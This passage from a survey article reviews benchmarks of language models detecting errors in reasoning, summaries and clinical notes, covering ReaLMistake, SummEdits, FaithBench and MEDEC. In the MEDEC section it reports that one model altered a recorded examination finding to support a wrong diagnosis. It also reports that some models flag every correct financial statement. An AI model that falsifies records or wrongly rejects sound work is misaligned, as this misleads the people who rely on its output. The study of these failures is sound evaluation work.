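*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on planted errors in reasoning about images, and found that detection still depended on the wording of the request. Omissions were the hardest errors for models to detect, and a model's verdicts on them also changed when it repeated the same check. Several of the errors in the Marla problem are omissions too. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model's verdict on each requirement stays the same after harmless changes to the prompt or to the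 form of the answer.

Kamoi and colleagues also tried three remedies that had worked for other tasks.

The simplest was self-consistency, running the same detector several times and taking the most common verdict. With five runs on a sample of 50 answers per task, GPT-4-0125 caught 22 of the 29 faulty maths problems instead of 19. It caught 5 of 31 errors instead of 4 on fact-checking, and 3 of 28 instead of 4 on answerability. Repeated runs can correct an occasional mistake by the detector, but they can't catch an error that it misses every time.

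Another remedy was a majority vote among three open models, each run with four prompts. On GPT-4's fact-checking answers, the panel caught 28% of the errors, against 83% for Llama 2 alone, and its precision was no better. The other two members, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B, flagged far fewer answers, so they mostly outvoted Llama 2. The panel included none of the strongest models, so the experiment doesn't rule out panels in general. The results with GPT-6.1 suggest that adding a second strong model from another developer could be much more useful than running the same model again.

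The last remedy was to give the detector written steps to follow. It had to read the prompt and the answer, check each requirement and explain the result before giving a verdict. The steps raised Claude 3 Opus's recall on GPT-4's maths problems by 20 points but lowered its recall on fact-checking by 32. GPT-4-0125's recall changed by less than 5 points on every task.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

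All the prompts required an explanation before the verdict. Kamoi and colleagues read the explanations that five detectors gave for 20 of GPT-4's answers in each task. GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus explained their verdicts fairly well but still made mistakes, especially on the maths problems. The three open models often gave wrong reasons even when their verdicts were right.

Llama 2, for example, correctly flagged the Marla problem, but only because it miscalculated that running at 12.8 kilometres per hour for 2.5 hours covers 3.2 kilometres. GPT-4-0125 identified the missing rounding but not the missing relative speed. Claude 3 Opus went through the specific requirements one at a time, declared each met, and passed the answer. Its explanation looks thorough, which could make a user more likely to trust the wrong verdict.

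On the Mick Adams item, four of the five detectors correctly flagged GPT-4's answer, and most identified that its conclusion should have been "not supported". But all five accepted the false claim that the BBC report confirms his birth in Widnes. Someone using their comments to correct the answer would have changed the conclusion but left that claim in. Recall therefore overstates how many errors these detectors identified.

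### Tests of newer models

The published ReaLMistake scores cover only models from early 2024, before reasoning models became available, so they are poor evidence about current systems. Reasoning models have since far outperformed GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Mistake, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* describes them as close to saturation on some of that benchmark's tasks. Claude Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on the physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues, which also contain natural errors. The published figures imply a balanced accuracy of 55% to 73% for GPT-4-0125 on the three ReaLMistake tasks. The texts are different, so the gap is only a rough indication of progress.

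*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that more closely resembles the ReaLMistake maths task. It contains 3,486 cases in which a detector sees an instruction, a model's answer and one requirement, and decides whether the answer meets the requirement. The failures are natural errors by open models, and most of the labels come from other models. Four models judged each case. Cases on which they agreed at once were dropped as too easy, and those on which they agreed after a second, closer look formed the easy set. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 then judged the remaining cases, and those on which these two agreed formed the hard set.

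GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84% on the easy set but only 56% on the hard set. Newer models varied greatly on the hard set:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on the hard set |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

The score for o3 is probably inflated, because o3 helped to set the labels. The labels also limit how well any detector can score. When people relabelled a sample of 160 cases from both sets, they agreed with the existing labels 85% of the time, so a detector that always gave the same answers as those people would score about as well as o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score is harder to explain by the labels, since it is barely above chance.

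Pan and colleagues also found that detectors were more accurate when they judged requirements one at a time rather than as a whole checklist, and that written reasoning improved accuracy further. The written steps in the ReaLMistake experiment called for similar checks, but all in a single response. Separating the checks may explain the difference in results, although the two experiments also used very different models.

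Kamoi and colleagues left subjective errors to later research. *JuICE* (2026) covers one kind, the cultural mistakes that local readers notice in stories, creative ideas and advice. A story set in Bangladesh might place a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. The benchmark contains 1,050 answers from three models, which 44 native speakers from four countries checked for cultural and linguistic errors. An error entered the final set only if everyone who validated it agreed.

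Detectors had to mark the faulty passage, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 51% (precision 46%, recall 55%), and GPT-5.5 was close behind. Claude Opus 4.7 had higher precision than Gemini (55%) but lower recall (36%). No detector caught more than 48% of the errors that were found by people rather than proposed by models. The precision figures may be somewhat low, because a detector gets no credit for marking a debatable passage if one validator disagreed.

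In 2024, strong models mostly erred by passing faulty answers, but some newer models have the opposite problem and reject correct ones. *FinVerBench* (2026) planted errors in financial statements and found that seven models from several developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 43 clean statements in one sample. The prompt or the statements may be partly responsible for such a uniform result, but the task was possible, since the older Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 planted errors in the same sample with no false alarms.

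A model can also be strict on one task and lenient on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the seven that flagged every clean financial statement. But in *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models detect false references to academic papers, the same model flagged 92% of the false references and only 16% of the genuine ones. Most of the false references it missed had swapped authors or a slightly altered title. As in the Mars crater example, these are small changes to something true, and catching them requires knowing the exact facts.

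## Can models spot a summary that contradicts its source?

A detector can check a summary against its source document, so it needs little outside knowledge. A summary is inconsistent if any statement in it contradicts the source or has no support there. Several benchmarks for detecting inconsistent summaries existed by 2023, but Laban and colleagues concluded that the labels in these benchmarks were too unreliable to measure the best models, so they built SummEdits.

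AggreFact, one of the older benchmarks, is a collection of news summaries with human labels. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 73.6% on it, slightly below the 76.0% of DAE, a small model built for the task. Laban and colleagues inspected the 101 summaries that GPT-4 called inconsistent but annotators had labeled consistent. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real inconsistency. At least 6% of AggreFact's labels were therefore wrong, and some of GPT-4's correct answers had been counted as errors.

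AggreFact also wrongly labels some supported claims as unsupported, an error that inspection could not reveal. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined a sample that included 94 claims from the CNN part of AggreFact, half of them labelled as unsupported by the article. After they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous cases, only 21 unsupported claims remained.

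In DialSummEval, a benchmark of dialogue summaries, three annotators rated the consistency of each summary from 1 to 5, with only moderate agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67). To score models' yes-or-no verdicts, researchers have to pick a cut-off on that scale, but there is no obvious place for one among the middle ratings. It is hard to say which model was wrong about summaries with an average rating of about 3.5, of which PaLM 2 accepted 94% and Claude 1.3 accepted 34%.

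### Starting from a correct summary

For SummEdits, an annotator first read a document and a short "seed" summary of it, and rejected the pair if the summary was badly written or inconsistent with the document. Only 58% of the seeds passed. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the seeds in five of the domains, and about 18% of those were inconsistent.

GPT-3.5-turbo then produced many lightly edited versions of each accepted seed, some of which changed the facts. The same annotator labelled each version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and Laban and colleagues discarded the borderline ones, about 6% of the total. Using the same annotator saved a lot of time, because someone who has just read the document and approved the seed only needs to judge whether a few changed words make it inconsistent.

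One seed summary reported that European Commission staff were being forced to delete TikTok from their work devices and from any personal devices that had work apps. A consistent edit changed "forced" to "instructed" and "delete" to "remove". An inconsistent edit stated that staff were not required to delete TikTok from their work devices but should remove it from their personal ones.

The finished benchmark has 6,348 summaries in ten domains, including news, podcasts, US legislation, sales calls and scenes from Shakespeare. About 37% are consistent with their sources. Annotation took around 150 hours and cost about $3,000, or $300 per domain. Laban and colleagues estimate that a new domain would have cost $6,000 with an older method that needed half an hour per summary.

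Annotator agreement on SummEdits, measured with Cohen's kappa (which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha), averaged 0.82 with all three labels and 0.92 without the borderline cases. Some of that rise is automatic, because the discarded cases were the ones annotators found hard to settle. Without them, a SummEdits score gives little information about how a detector handles summaries on which careful readers disagree.

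### Scores on SummEdits, from 2023 to 2026

Most language models did badly on SummEdits in 2023. Claude 1.3 had a balanced accuracy of 59.8% and GPT-3.5-turbo 71.3%, while QAFactEval, a specialised method that compares answers drawn from the document with answers drawn from the summary, reached 65.7%. GPT-4 was well ahead at 82.4%. The table shows GPT-4's balanced accuracy (%) in four of the domains and overall.

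| | US legislation | Shakespeare | Chats | Meetings | All ten domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4, also shown the seed summary | 85.5 | 96.6 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Human annotators | 87.5 | 96.9 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 90.9 |

The middle row shows GPT-4's score when it saw the correct seed summary next to the edited one. It could then look for differences between two short texts, and its score rose to within two points of the human score. GPT-4 could therefore usually tell whether an edit changed the facts. Its main difficulty was checking a summary against a long document without knowing which words to suspect.

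The human annotators had also seen the seed summary, since the protocol required them to approve it before judging the edits. GPT-4's score with the seed, 88.9%, is therefore the fairer comparison with people, and the gap of more than eight points in the headline scores exaggerates the human advantage. A real user has no seed summary to offer, so 82.4% is still the better guide to how useful GPT-4 would have been.

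Some kinds of error were easier to detect than others. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on summaries with an inserted negation such as "not", 87.0% on those with an invented fact, and 81% to 82% on those with a word swapped for its opposite or with an altered name or phrase. It also did better when a summary contained several kinds of edit, scoring 81.0% with one kind and 94.3% with four. The detector needs to notice only one error to give the right yes-or-no verdict, so a summary with several gives it more chances. These breakdowns are approximate because GPT-4 itself assigned the edit types, with an F1 of 0.85 against a person's labels.

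The newest result on SummEdits, from October 2026, covers only a small part of the benchmark. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 146 chat and meeting summaries, half of them consistent with their sources. When prompted only for a verdict, the model accepted 91.1% of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones, a balanced accuracy of about 84%. GPT-4 scored 80% to 83% in the same two domains three years earlier.

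That is surprisingly little progress. With 73 summaries of each kind, the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower, and Sonnet 5.5 is not the strongest current model. People score only about 90% in these domains, so there is limited room for improvement. Even so, Sonnet 5.5 missed nearly a quarter of the errors in short summaries of conversations, despite having the full text.

Asgari and colleagues also gave Sonnet 5.5 a checklist and counted a summary as consistent only if it passed every item. With ten items, the model caught 83.6% of the inconsistent summaries but passed only 76.7% of the consistent ones, and balanced accuracy fell to about 80%. Each added item was another chance for a false alarm, as with GPT-4's step-by-step verdicts on BIG-Bench Mistake.

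### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

The graded explanations of the Mary Berry summary come from a study that Laban and colleagues did before building SummEdits. The study used 125 faulty news sentences and 25 correct ones from FactCC, a benchmark built by using simple rules to insert errors such as a changed date or pronoun.

Nine of the sixteen models explained the error correctly less than 10% of the time. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard did so more than half the time. Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of explanations. With the simplest prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo had a balanced accuracy of 84% and Claude 1.3 had 76%, but GPT-3.5-turbo gave only about half as many correct explanations as Claude 1.3.

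In another test on the faulty sentences, the models had to flag one type of error and ignore the other four. GPT-4 flagged nearly every sentence that contained the target type, but its precision was only 20% to 31%. Each type appeared in a fifth of the sentences, so flagging every sentence would have given a precision of 20%. GPT-4 was detecting errors but largely ignoring the instruction to report only one type.

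FactCC's errors were also too simple to separate good detectors from bad ones. SummaC, a small specialised model, beat GPT-4 on FactCC with 96.8%, but scored only 58.8% on SummEdits.

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) designed *SummExecEdit* to have harder errors and to score explanations as a standard part of the test. The editing model names an exact phrase to replace instead of rewriting the whole summary. It also gives the replacement and explains why the result is inconsistent, and a program then makes the swap. This discourages broad edits that introduce several errors, which had made parts of SummEdits easy.

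In a trial, two of the researchers graded about 600 edits by hand. When Claude 3 Opus replaced phrases, 49% of its edits were inconsistent, limited in scope and hard to spot, compared with 32% when it rewrote whole summaries. Replacing phrases also raised GPT-4 Turbo's share from 23% to 46%, but did not raise GPT-3.5-turbo's. The method therefore depends on a capable model, and Thorat and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus for the full benchmark. They also used GPT-4 Turbo to filter out swaps of opposites and simple changes to dates and numbers. The benchmark combines 2,121 inconsistent summaries made this way with 2,120 consistent ones from SummEdits.

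The best detection accuracy was 73.7%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each inconsistent summary, Thorat and colleagues also calculated a joint score:

joint score = detection (0 or 1) × explanation (0, 0.5 or 1)

GPT-4o graded the explanations by comparing them with the editor's. Claude 3 Opus had the best average joint score, 0.49. It detected 67% of the inconsistent summaries and explained its correct detections fairly well, but it may have had an advantage because it had written some of the edits and reference explanations.

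Claude 3.5 Sonnet's joint score was 0.37, because it flagged only 54% of the inconsistent summaries. Its high accuracy came largely from correctly accepting about 94% of the consistent ones. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, had almost the same joint score, although its accuracy was only 61%. The joint score covers only inconsistent summaries, so wrongly flagging about half of the consistent ones did not lower Mixtral's score.

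Thorat and colleagues examined 350 faulty explanations. In 45% of them, the model pointed to an unrelated part of the text. In another 29%, it identified the error but added irrelevant criticisms, and in 15% it criticized the summary for leaving something out. Even when models were told in advance that a summary was inconsistent, the best explanation score was 0.71, so they still often failed to identify the error.

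All of these models are now old. In a newer comparison, *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the explanations that accompanied correct verdicts. GPT-5.2's explanations scored 98 out of 100 for helpfulness, and GPT-4o's scored 85. This suggests improvement, but a helpfulness rating is a weaker test than checking whether an explanation names a planted error.

### Natural errors and disputed cases

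Benchmarks of natural errors avoid the usual objection to planted errors, such as those in SummEdits and SummExecEdit, but annotators of natural errors have to decide how far a summary may go beyond the exact words of its source.

Asgari and colleagues repeated the Sonnet 5.5 experiment on 160 answers and news summaries from RAGTruth, a collection of naturally occurring errors in texts that models wrote from supplied documents. When asked for a simple verdict, Sonnet 5.5 caught 88.1% of the faulty texts and passed 80.6% of the sound ones. With a ten-item checklist, it passed only 41.2% of the sound ones. On answers to questions, the checklist item that caused the most false alarms forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports. The human annotators had accepted such light inference, which is often necessary to answer a question from several passages.

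*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 summaries by ten models. Its annotators could mark unsupported content as unwanted, as benign if common knowledge made it acceptable, or as questionable if readers might disagree about it. The annotators often disagreed at first. Even after discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 when only consistent and unwanted summaries were counted, and 0.58 when questionable ones were included as a separate class.

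The best detector of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of just 58% on FaithBench. This score doesn't measure how well it does on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues chose articles whose summaries divided five existing detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, so easy cases are rare.

The disputed labels also lowered the scores. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) removed the benign and questionable summaries in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* and labelled the rest by majority vote of the annotators. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 56% to 62.5% with essentially the same prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, using a different prompt, reached 68.8%. It reached 84.0% when it was also given nine other summaries of the same article with their human annotations. It may have learned the annotators' standards from these examples, or only which parts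 of the article tended to cause mistakes.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to define the disputed cases more precisely in a benchmark called VeriGray. One article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is true, but only a reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket can confirm it from the article. VeriGray has a separate label for sentences that can only be confirmed with outside knowledge, and about 9% of its 2,044 sentences received it.

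Many of VeriGray's articles also appear in FaithBench, and Ding and colleagues disagree with some of FaithBench's labels. In one article, the five holes-in-one scored on a single day equalled a record from 2002. A summary wrongly says one player tied the record by scoring two. One of FaithBench's four annotators called this benign and two called it questionable, although the article does not support it.

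GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% on VeriGray, excluding the disputed sentences. It caught 71% of the unfaithful sentences and accepted about 94% of the faithful ones (calculated from the other two figures). DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, caught 65% of the unfaithful sentences, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 caught 21%. GPT-5's score may be slightly too high, because it was one of five models used to find possible labelling mistakes before the annotators settled the final labels.

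### Why the rankings change

Tamber and colleagues ran the same detectors on four sets of summaries, so the detectors' rankings can be compared directly across sets. The figures below show each detector's balanced accuracy, in per cent, when judging whole summaries. The three general models used the same prompt. MiniCheck is a small model trained to check statements against documents.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meeting summaries | FaithBench |
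|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3 | 81.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |

MiniCheck came first on the meeting summaries and a distant last on FaithBench, and o3-mini did the reverse. The prompt also affected the ranking. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 68.8% on the meeting summaries with this prompt and 83.4% with another, which would have put it first in the table.

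A detector can look much better on one benchmark than on another. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a family of small models trained on planted errors and reported that the best of them matched GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. It also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines existing datasets of statements with human labels for whether a document supports them. According to *HalluGuard* (2025), the open model Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 90% on one of these datasets and 60% on another.

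The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck ranked first in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of GPT-4. Faulty labels may explain part of that success. Seo and colleagues checked 1,749 items, mostly from LLM-AggreFact, and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. On the original data, MiniCheck ranked second of nine detectors, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just ahead of OpenAI's o1. After the data was cleaned up, MiniCheck ranked fifth, four points behind o1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still first.

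The clean-up might have favoured large models, because people reviewed only items where at least one of four large models disagreed with the label. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, and human reviewers made the final decisions, but errors that large models share could still have gone unnoticed. Other tests still support MiniCheck's lower ranking. It scored 60.0% on SummExecEdit, where the best general model reached 73.7%, and 60.8% on VeriGray, more than 20 points behind GPT-5.

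Small detectors can still perform well. Si and colleagues tested newer models on the cleaned LLM-AggreFact data and one additional dataset. Their own 8-billion-parameter detector, FaithLens, averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. Extended reasoning helped here too, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's average from 76.8 to 84.4.

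Most of those datasets contain answers to questions or other claims. On the four that contain only summaries, the models rank in a different order again. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning averages about 85, FaithLens 84, GPT-5.2 81 and MiniCheck 74. These four datasets contain only about 350 statements in total, too few to establish which of the top three models is best at checking summaries.

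## Can models find and correct errors in clinical notes?

Unlike a summary, a clinical note usually has no source to check it against, so finding an error requires either medical knowledge or detecting that two parts of the note conflict. MEDEC, a benchmark by Ben Abacha and colleagues, tests whether models can do this on 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains one planted error.

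The errors are of five types: wrong diagnosis, wrong next step in managing the patient, wrong treatment, wrong drug, and wrong organism named as the cause of an infection. Ben Abacha and colleagues chose these types based on the most common kinds of questions in medical board exams, so they may not be the most common errors in real records.

### Exam questions and hospital notes

Most of the texts (3,360) started as multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public collection of medical exam questions. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the best next step. Four annotators with medical backgrounds wrote one of the answer options into the middle or end of the description, using the right option to make a correct text and a wrong option to make a faulty one.

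The other 488 texts are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems, written between 2009 and 2021. Each summarises a patient's condition and gives reasons for the treatment. Four medical students planted errors in half of the notes by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader might find it from the note alone. Researchers must sign a data agreement to use these notes, and Ben Abacha and colleagues state that no language model had been exposed to them before.

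The test set has 925 texts, 597 based on exams and 328 from the hospitals. Of these, 475 contain an error.

### One note, three outputs

In one of the exam-based notes, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. MEDEC numbers the sentences from zero. Sentence 4 gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and cites two findings from the physical examination. Sentence 5 adds that there were no audible murmurs. The planted error is the diagnosis, which should be hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The correct outputs are:

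- **Flag:** 1.
- **Sentence:** 4.
- **Correction:** sentence 4 again, with the right diagnosis in it.

For a correct note, the outputs would be 0, −1 and "NA".

GPT-4, GPT-4o and two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, wrote the reference correction word for word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also flagged the note, but it replaced sentence 5 with a statement that a murmur is present, on the grounds that aortic stenosis typically causes one. The original sentence did contradict the diagnosis, but Claude changed the observation to fit the wrong diagnosis. In a real record, that edit would add a false examination finding and make the wrong diagnosis look better supported.

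### Models and doctors in late 2024

Ben Abacha and colleagues tested nine models and two doctors. They told the models in the prompt that each text was either correct or contained one error. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, at detecting whether a text had an error and at locating the sentence that contained it. It also shows how similar the corrections were to the reference (maximum 1).

| | Flag | Sentence | Correction |
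|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 65.6 | 0.28 |
| o1-mini | 69.1 | 59.7 | 0.62 |
| o1-preview | 67.5 | 61.4 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 65.7 | 55.7 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1 | 35.4 | 0.39 |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 0.45 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 0.71 |

Flagging every note would score 51.4% on the first task, so even the best models were far from reliable. Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that doctors still outperformed the models. Doctor 1 clearly did at flagging notes, but Doctor 2 was only 1.4 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both doctors were within about a point of it on the sentence task. The comparison is approximate because the doctors labelled only 569 of the 925 notes.

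Seventeen teams had already competed on the dataset in the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 shared task. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of five of their systems. Medifact got 73.7% of the flags right, more than any other model in the table, using a lightweight classifier rather than a large language model for this step. A small classifier is unlikely to know more medicine than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may have learned regularities in how the annotators planted errors. Medifact did worse on sentences, at 60.0%.

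Ben Abacha and colleagues don't report specificity, but it can be calculated from their recall figures for each type of error. Multiplying each recall figure by the number of errors of that type gives the number caught.

| Error type | Faulty notes | Caught by o1-preview | Caught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 174 | 168 | 104 |
| Management | 168 | 157 | 103 |
| Treatment | 58 | 54 | 35 |
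| Drug | 57 | 55 | 40 |
| Organism | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| All | 475 | 452 | 297 |

So o1-preview caught 452 of 475 errors, or 95%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 297, or 63%. The remaining correct verdicts must be on correct notes:

o1-preview: 67.46% of 925 = 624 correct verdicts; 624 − 452 = 172 of 450 correct notes cleared, or 38%

Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 70.16% of 925 = 649 correct verdicts; 649 − 297 = 352 of 450 correct notes cleared, or 78%

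A note correctly judged error-free also counts as a success in the published sentence scores, so they can be used to check the calculation. Repeating it with those scores gives 172 and 352 again.

The two models had nearly the same flag accuracy, but o1-preview raised many more false alarms. It flagged 730 of the 925 notes, 278 of them wrongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised only 98 false alarms but missed 178 errors. False alarms are a bigger problem in everyday use, where errors are rarer. In the faulty notes they flagged, o1-preview found the sentence with the error 88% of the time and Claude 86%.

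The doctors' accuracy was more even across notes with errors and correct notes. If the notes they read had the same mix of errors as the full test set, Doctor 1 caught about 81% of the errors and cleared about 78% of the correct notes, while Doctor 2 caught about 71% and cleared about 72%. Doctor 1 therefore beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by catching many more errors with the same rate of false alarms.

### Why the best detector came last on correction

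Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of any model at detecting errors and locating the sentences that contained them, but lowest at correcting them. Even Phi-3, a small model that located the error far less often, scored higher on correction. Some of Claude's corrections were wrong, as in the baseball note, but the scoring method also penalised correct answers.

The correction score averages three measures of similarity to the reference sentence, none of which checks whether the correction is medically correct. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. BERTScore uses a neural network to compare the words' meanings in context, and BLEURT uses one trained to predict human ratings.

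In another test note, a four-year-old boy has had repeated bacterial infections, and two of his mother's brothers died after similar complaints. The reference correction changes the diagnosis to Bruton agammaglobulinemia, an inherited immune disorder. GPT-4, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease.

Counting words shows how this affects the score. The reference sentence has 17 words, and the version with "X-linked" matches 16 of them. The usual form of ROUGE-1 balances the share of matching words in each sentence, like F1:

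2 × 16 / (17 + 17) ≈ 0.94

The penalty for the synonym is small. The more serious problem is that the uncorrected sentence also matches 15 of the 17 words and would score about 0.86. A detector could copy the wrong diagnosis and score only 0.08 lower than one that got it right.

Added explanation costs much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the corrected sentence and then went on to say where the error was and why. With 60 extra words that don't appear in the reference, the score would be:

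2 × 16 / (17 + 77) ≈ 0.34

A clinician might well prefer the answer with the explanation, but it would score far below the answer that copied the error. The instructions were to give only the sentence number and the corrected sentence, so Claude did depart from them, but that is a formatting mistake rather than a medical one.

The doctors' scores show the same effect. Doctor 1 was better than Doctor 2 at detecting errors but scored lower on correcting them, 0.45 against 0.71. Doctor 1 tended to write longer corrections in their own words, while Doctor 2 often kept the original sentence and changed only the diagnosis. In the baseball note, both named hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, but only Doctor 2's wording matched the reference exactly. Their answers sometimes differed in substance too. For the boy with infections, Doctor 1 suggested a different inherited form of the disease and called for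 further evaluation.

The set of corrections scored also differs between detectors, because Ben Abacha and colleagues compute similarity only when both the reference and the detector provide a correction. Missed errors and needless corrections to sound notes therefore don't lower the correction score. o1-preview's 0.70 covers nearly all the faulty notes, while Claude's 0.28 covers fewer than two-thirds of them, but o1-preview's 278 false alarms don't affect its score.

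Some notes may not have a single right correction. In one note, a 50-year-old woman has fatigue, heartburn and mild anaemia, and is given a test for hidden blood in her stool. The reference correction replaces the test with a referral for an endoscopy, because that was the best answer to the exam question. Doctor 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the note as correct, Doctor 1 called for a test for human papillomavirus, and several OpenAI models removed a vitamin B12 supplement. None of them proposed the endoscopy. Ordering a stool test is a less clear-cut error than making a wrong diagnosis, even if the exam question has one best answer.

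### Public exam texts and private hospital notes

The two parts of the test set gave quite different results. Each cell below gives flag accuracy and then sentence accuracy, in per cent.

| | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 72.9 / 68.8 | 57.6 / 47.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5 / 63.5 | 75.0 / 69.5 |
| Doctor 1 | 81.3 / 76.7 | 76.0 / 41.8 |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9 / 64.6 | 77.2 / 71.3 |

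o1-preview's accuracy at flagging errors fell from 73% on the exam texts to 58% on the private notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest this is because the exam texts come from public material, so models may have seen the questions during training but can't have seen the private notes.

The published figures indicate that the fall came mainly from false alarms. o1-preview misclassified 139 of the 328 hospital notes. It missed only 23 errors in the whole test set, so at least 116 of the 139 were correct notes that it flagged as having errors. If half of the hospital notes in the test set are correct, as in the full collection, it flagged at least 70% of the correct ones. It flagged at most 57% of the correct exam texts.

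Memorisation could explain this pattern, because a model that has seen an exam question could recognise the right answer in a note and judge the note correct with more confidence. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the hospital notes, even though MedQA had been public for years when Anthropic trained the model. Doctor 2 also did better on the hospital notes, so they aren't simply harder.

A different explanation is that real notes are likely to contain abbreviations, gaps and debatable decisions, which would produce more false alarms from a detector already inclined to flag errors. MEDEC also treats the unaltered hospital notes as correct, although real notes sometimes contain mistakes. Testing models on new exam-style texts, based on questions written after their training, would help to distinguish these explanations from memorisation.

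On the hospital notes, Doctor 1 gave the right flag for 76% but the right sentence for only 42%. In about a third of all the notes, Doctor 1 correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong place. This may be partly because each planted error had to contradict two other parts of the note. A reader who finds a contradiction still has to decide which side is wrong, and Claude made the wrong choice in the baseball note.

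### Ten error types in three languages

*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test to Chinese and Arabic, with 1,024 English, 1,000 Chinese and 482 Arabic texts. It keeps MEDEC's five error types and adds five more: misread laboratory values, and mistakes about physiology, tissue samples, anatomy and epidemiology. Most of the texts again come from exam questions, which language models turned into notes containing either the right answer or a randomly chosen wrong one. Clinicians supplied real cases for some of the rarer error types.

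Two clinicians then reviewed the texts in each language, and the researchers revised any item that either clinician criticised. The review found that 7.5% of items in the English test set were mislabelled, but about 60% of those mistakes confused management errors with treatment errors, which doesn't affect whether a note counts as containing an error. In Chinese, one clinician found problems in 5% of items and the other in 6.5%, mostly with units of measurement. The Arabic texts had more serious problems. About 12% contained problems such as outdated procedures or clinically inappropriate corrections, and another 5% had spelling mistakes.

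The table shows flag accuracy and then sentence accuracy for four of the models. Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro is a reasoning model from ByteDance, and MedGemma 27B is a Google model trained on medical material.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 77.9 / 77.4 | 75.0 / 73.5 | 67.0 / 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2 / 57.7 | 73.5 / 70.5 | 71.1 / 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.6 / 34.6 | 63.0 / 20.5 | 68.0 / 32.0 |
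| MedGemma 27B | 54.3 / 24.5 | 60.5 / 28.5 | 55.2 / 24.0 |

Medical training gave MedGemma no advantage. Ma and colleagues suggest that such models learn to recall facts, while error detection needs broader reasoning. Doubao was clearly the best in English, but the Arabic ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 97 Arabic notes, which would make DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o only three notes.

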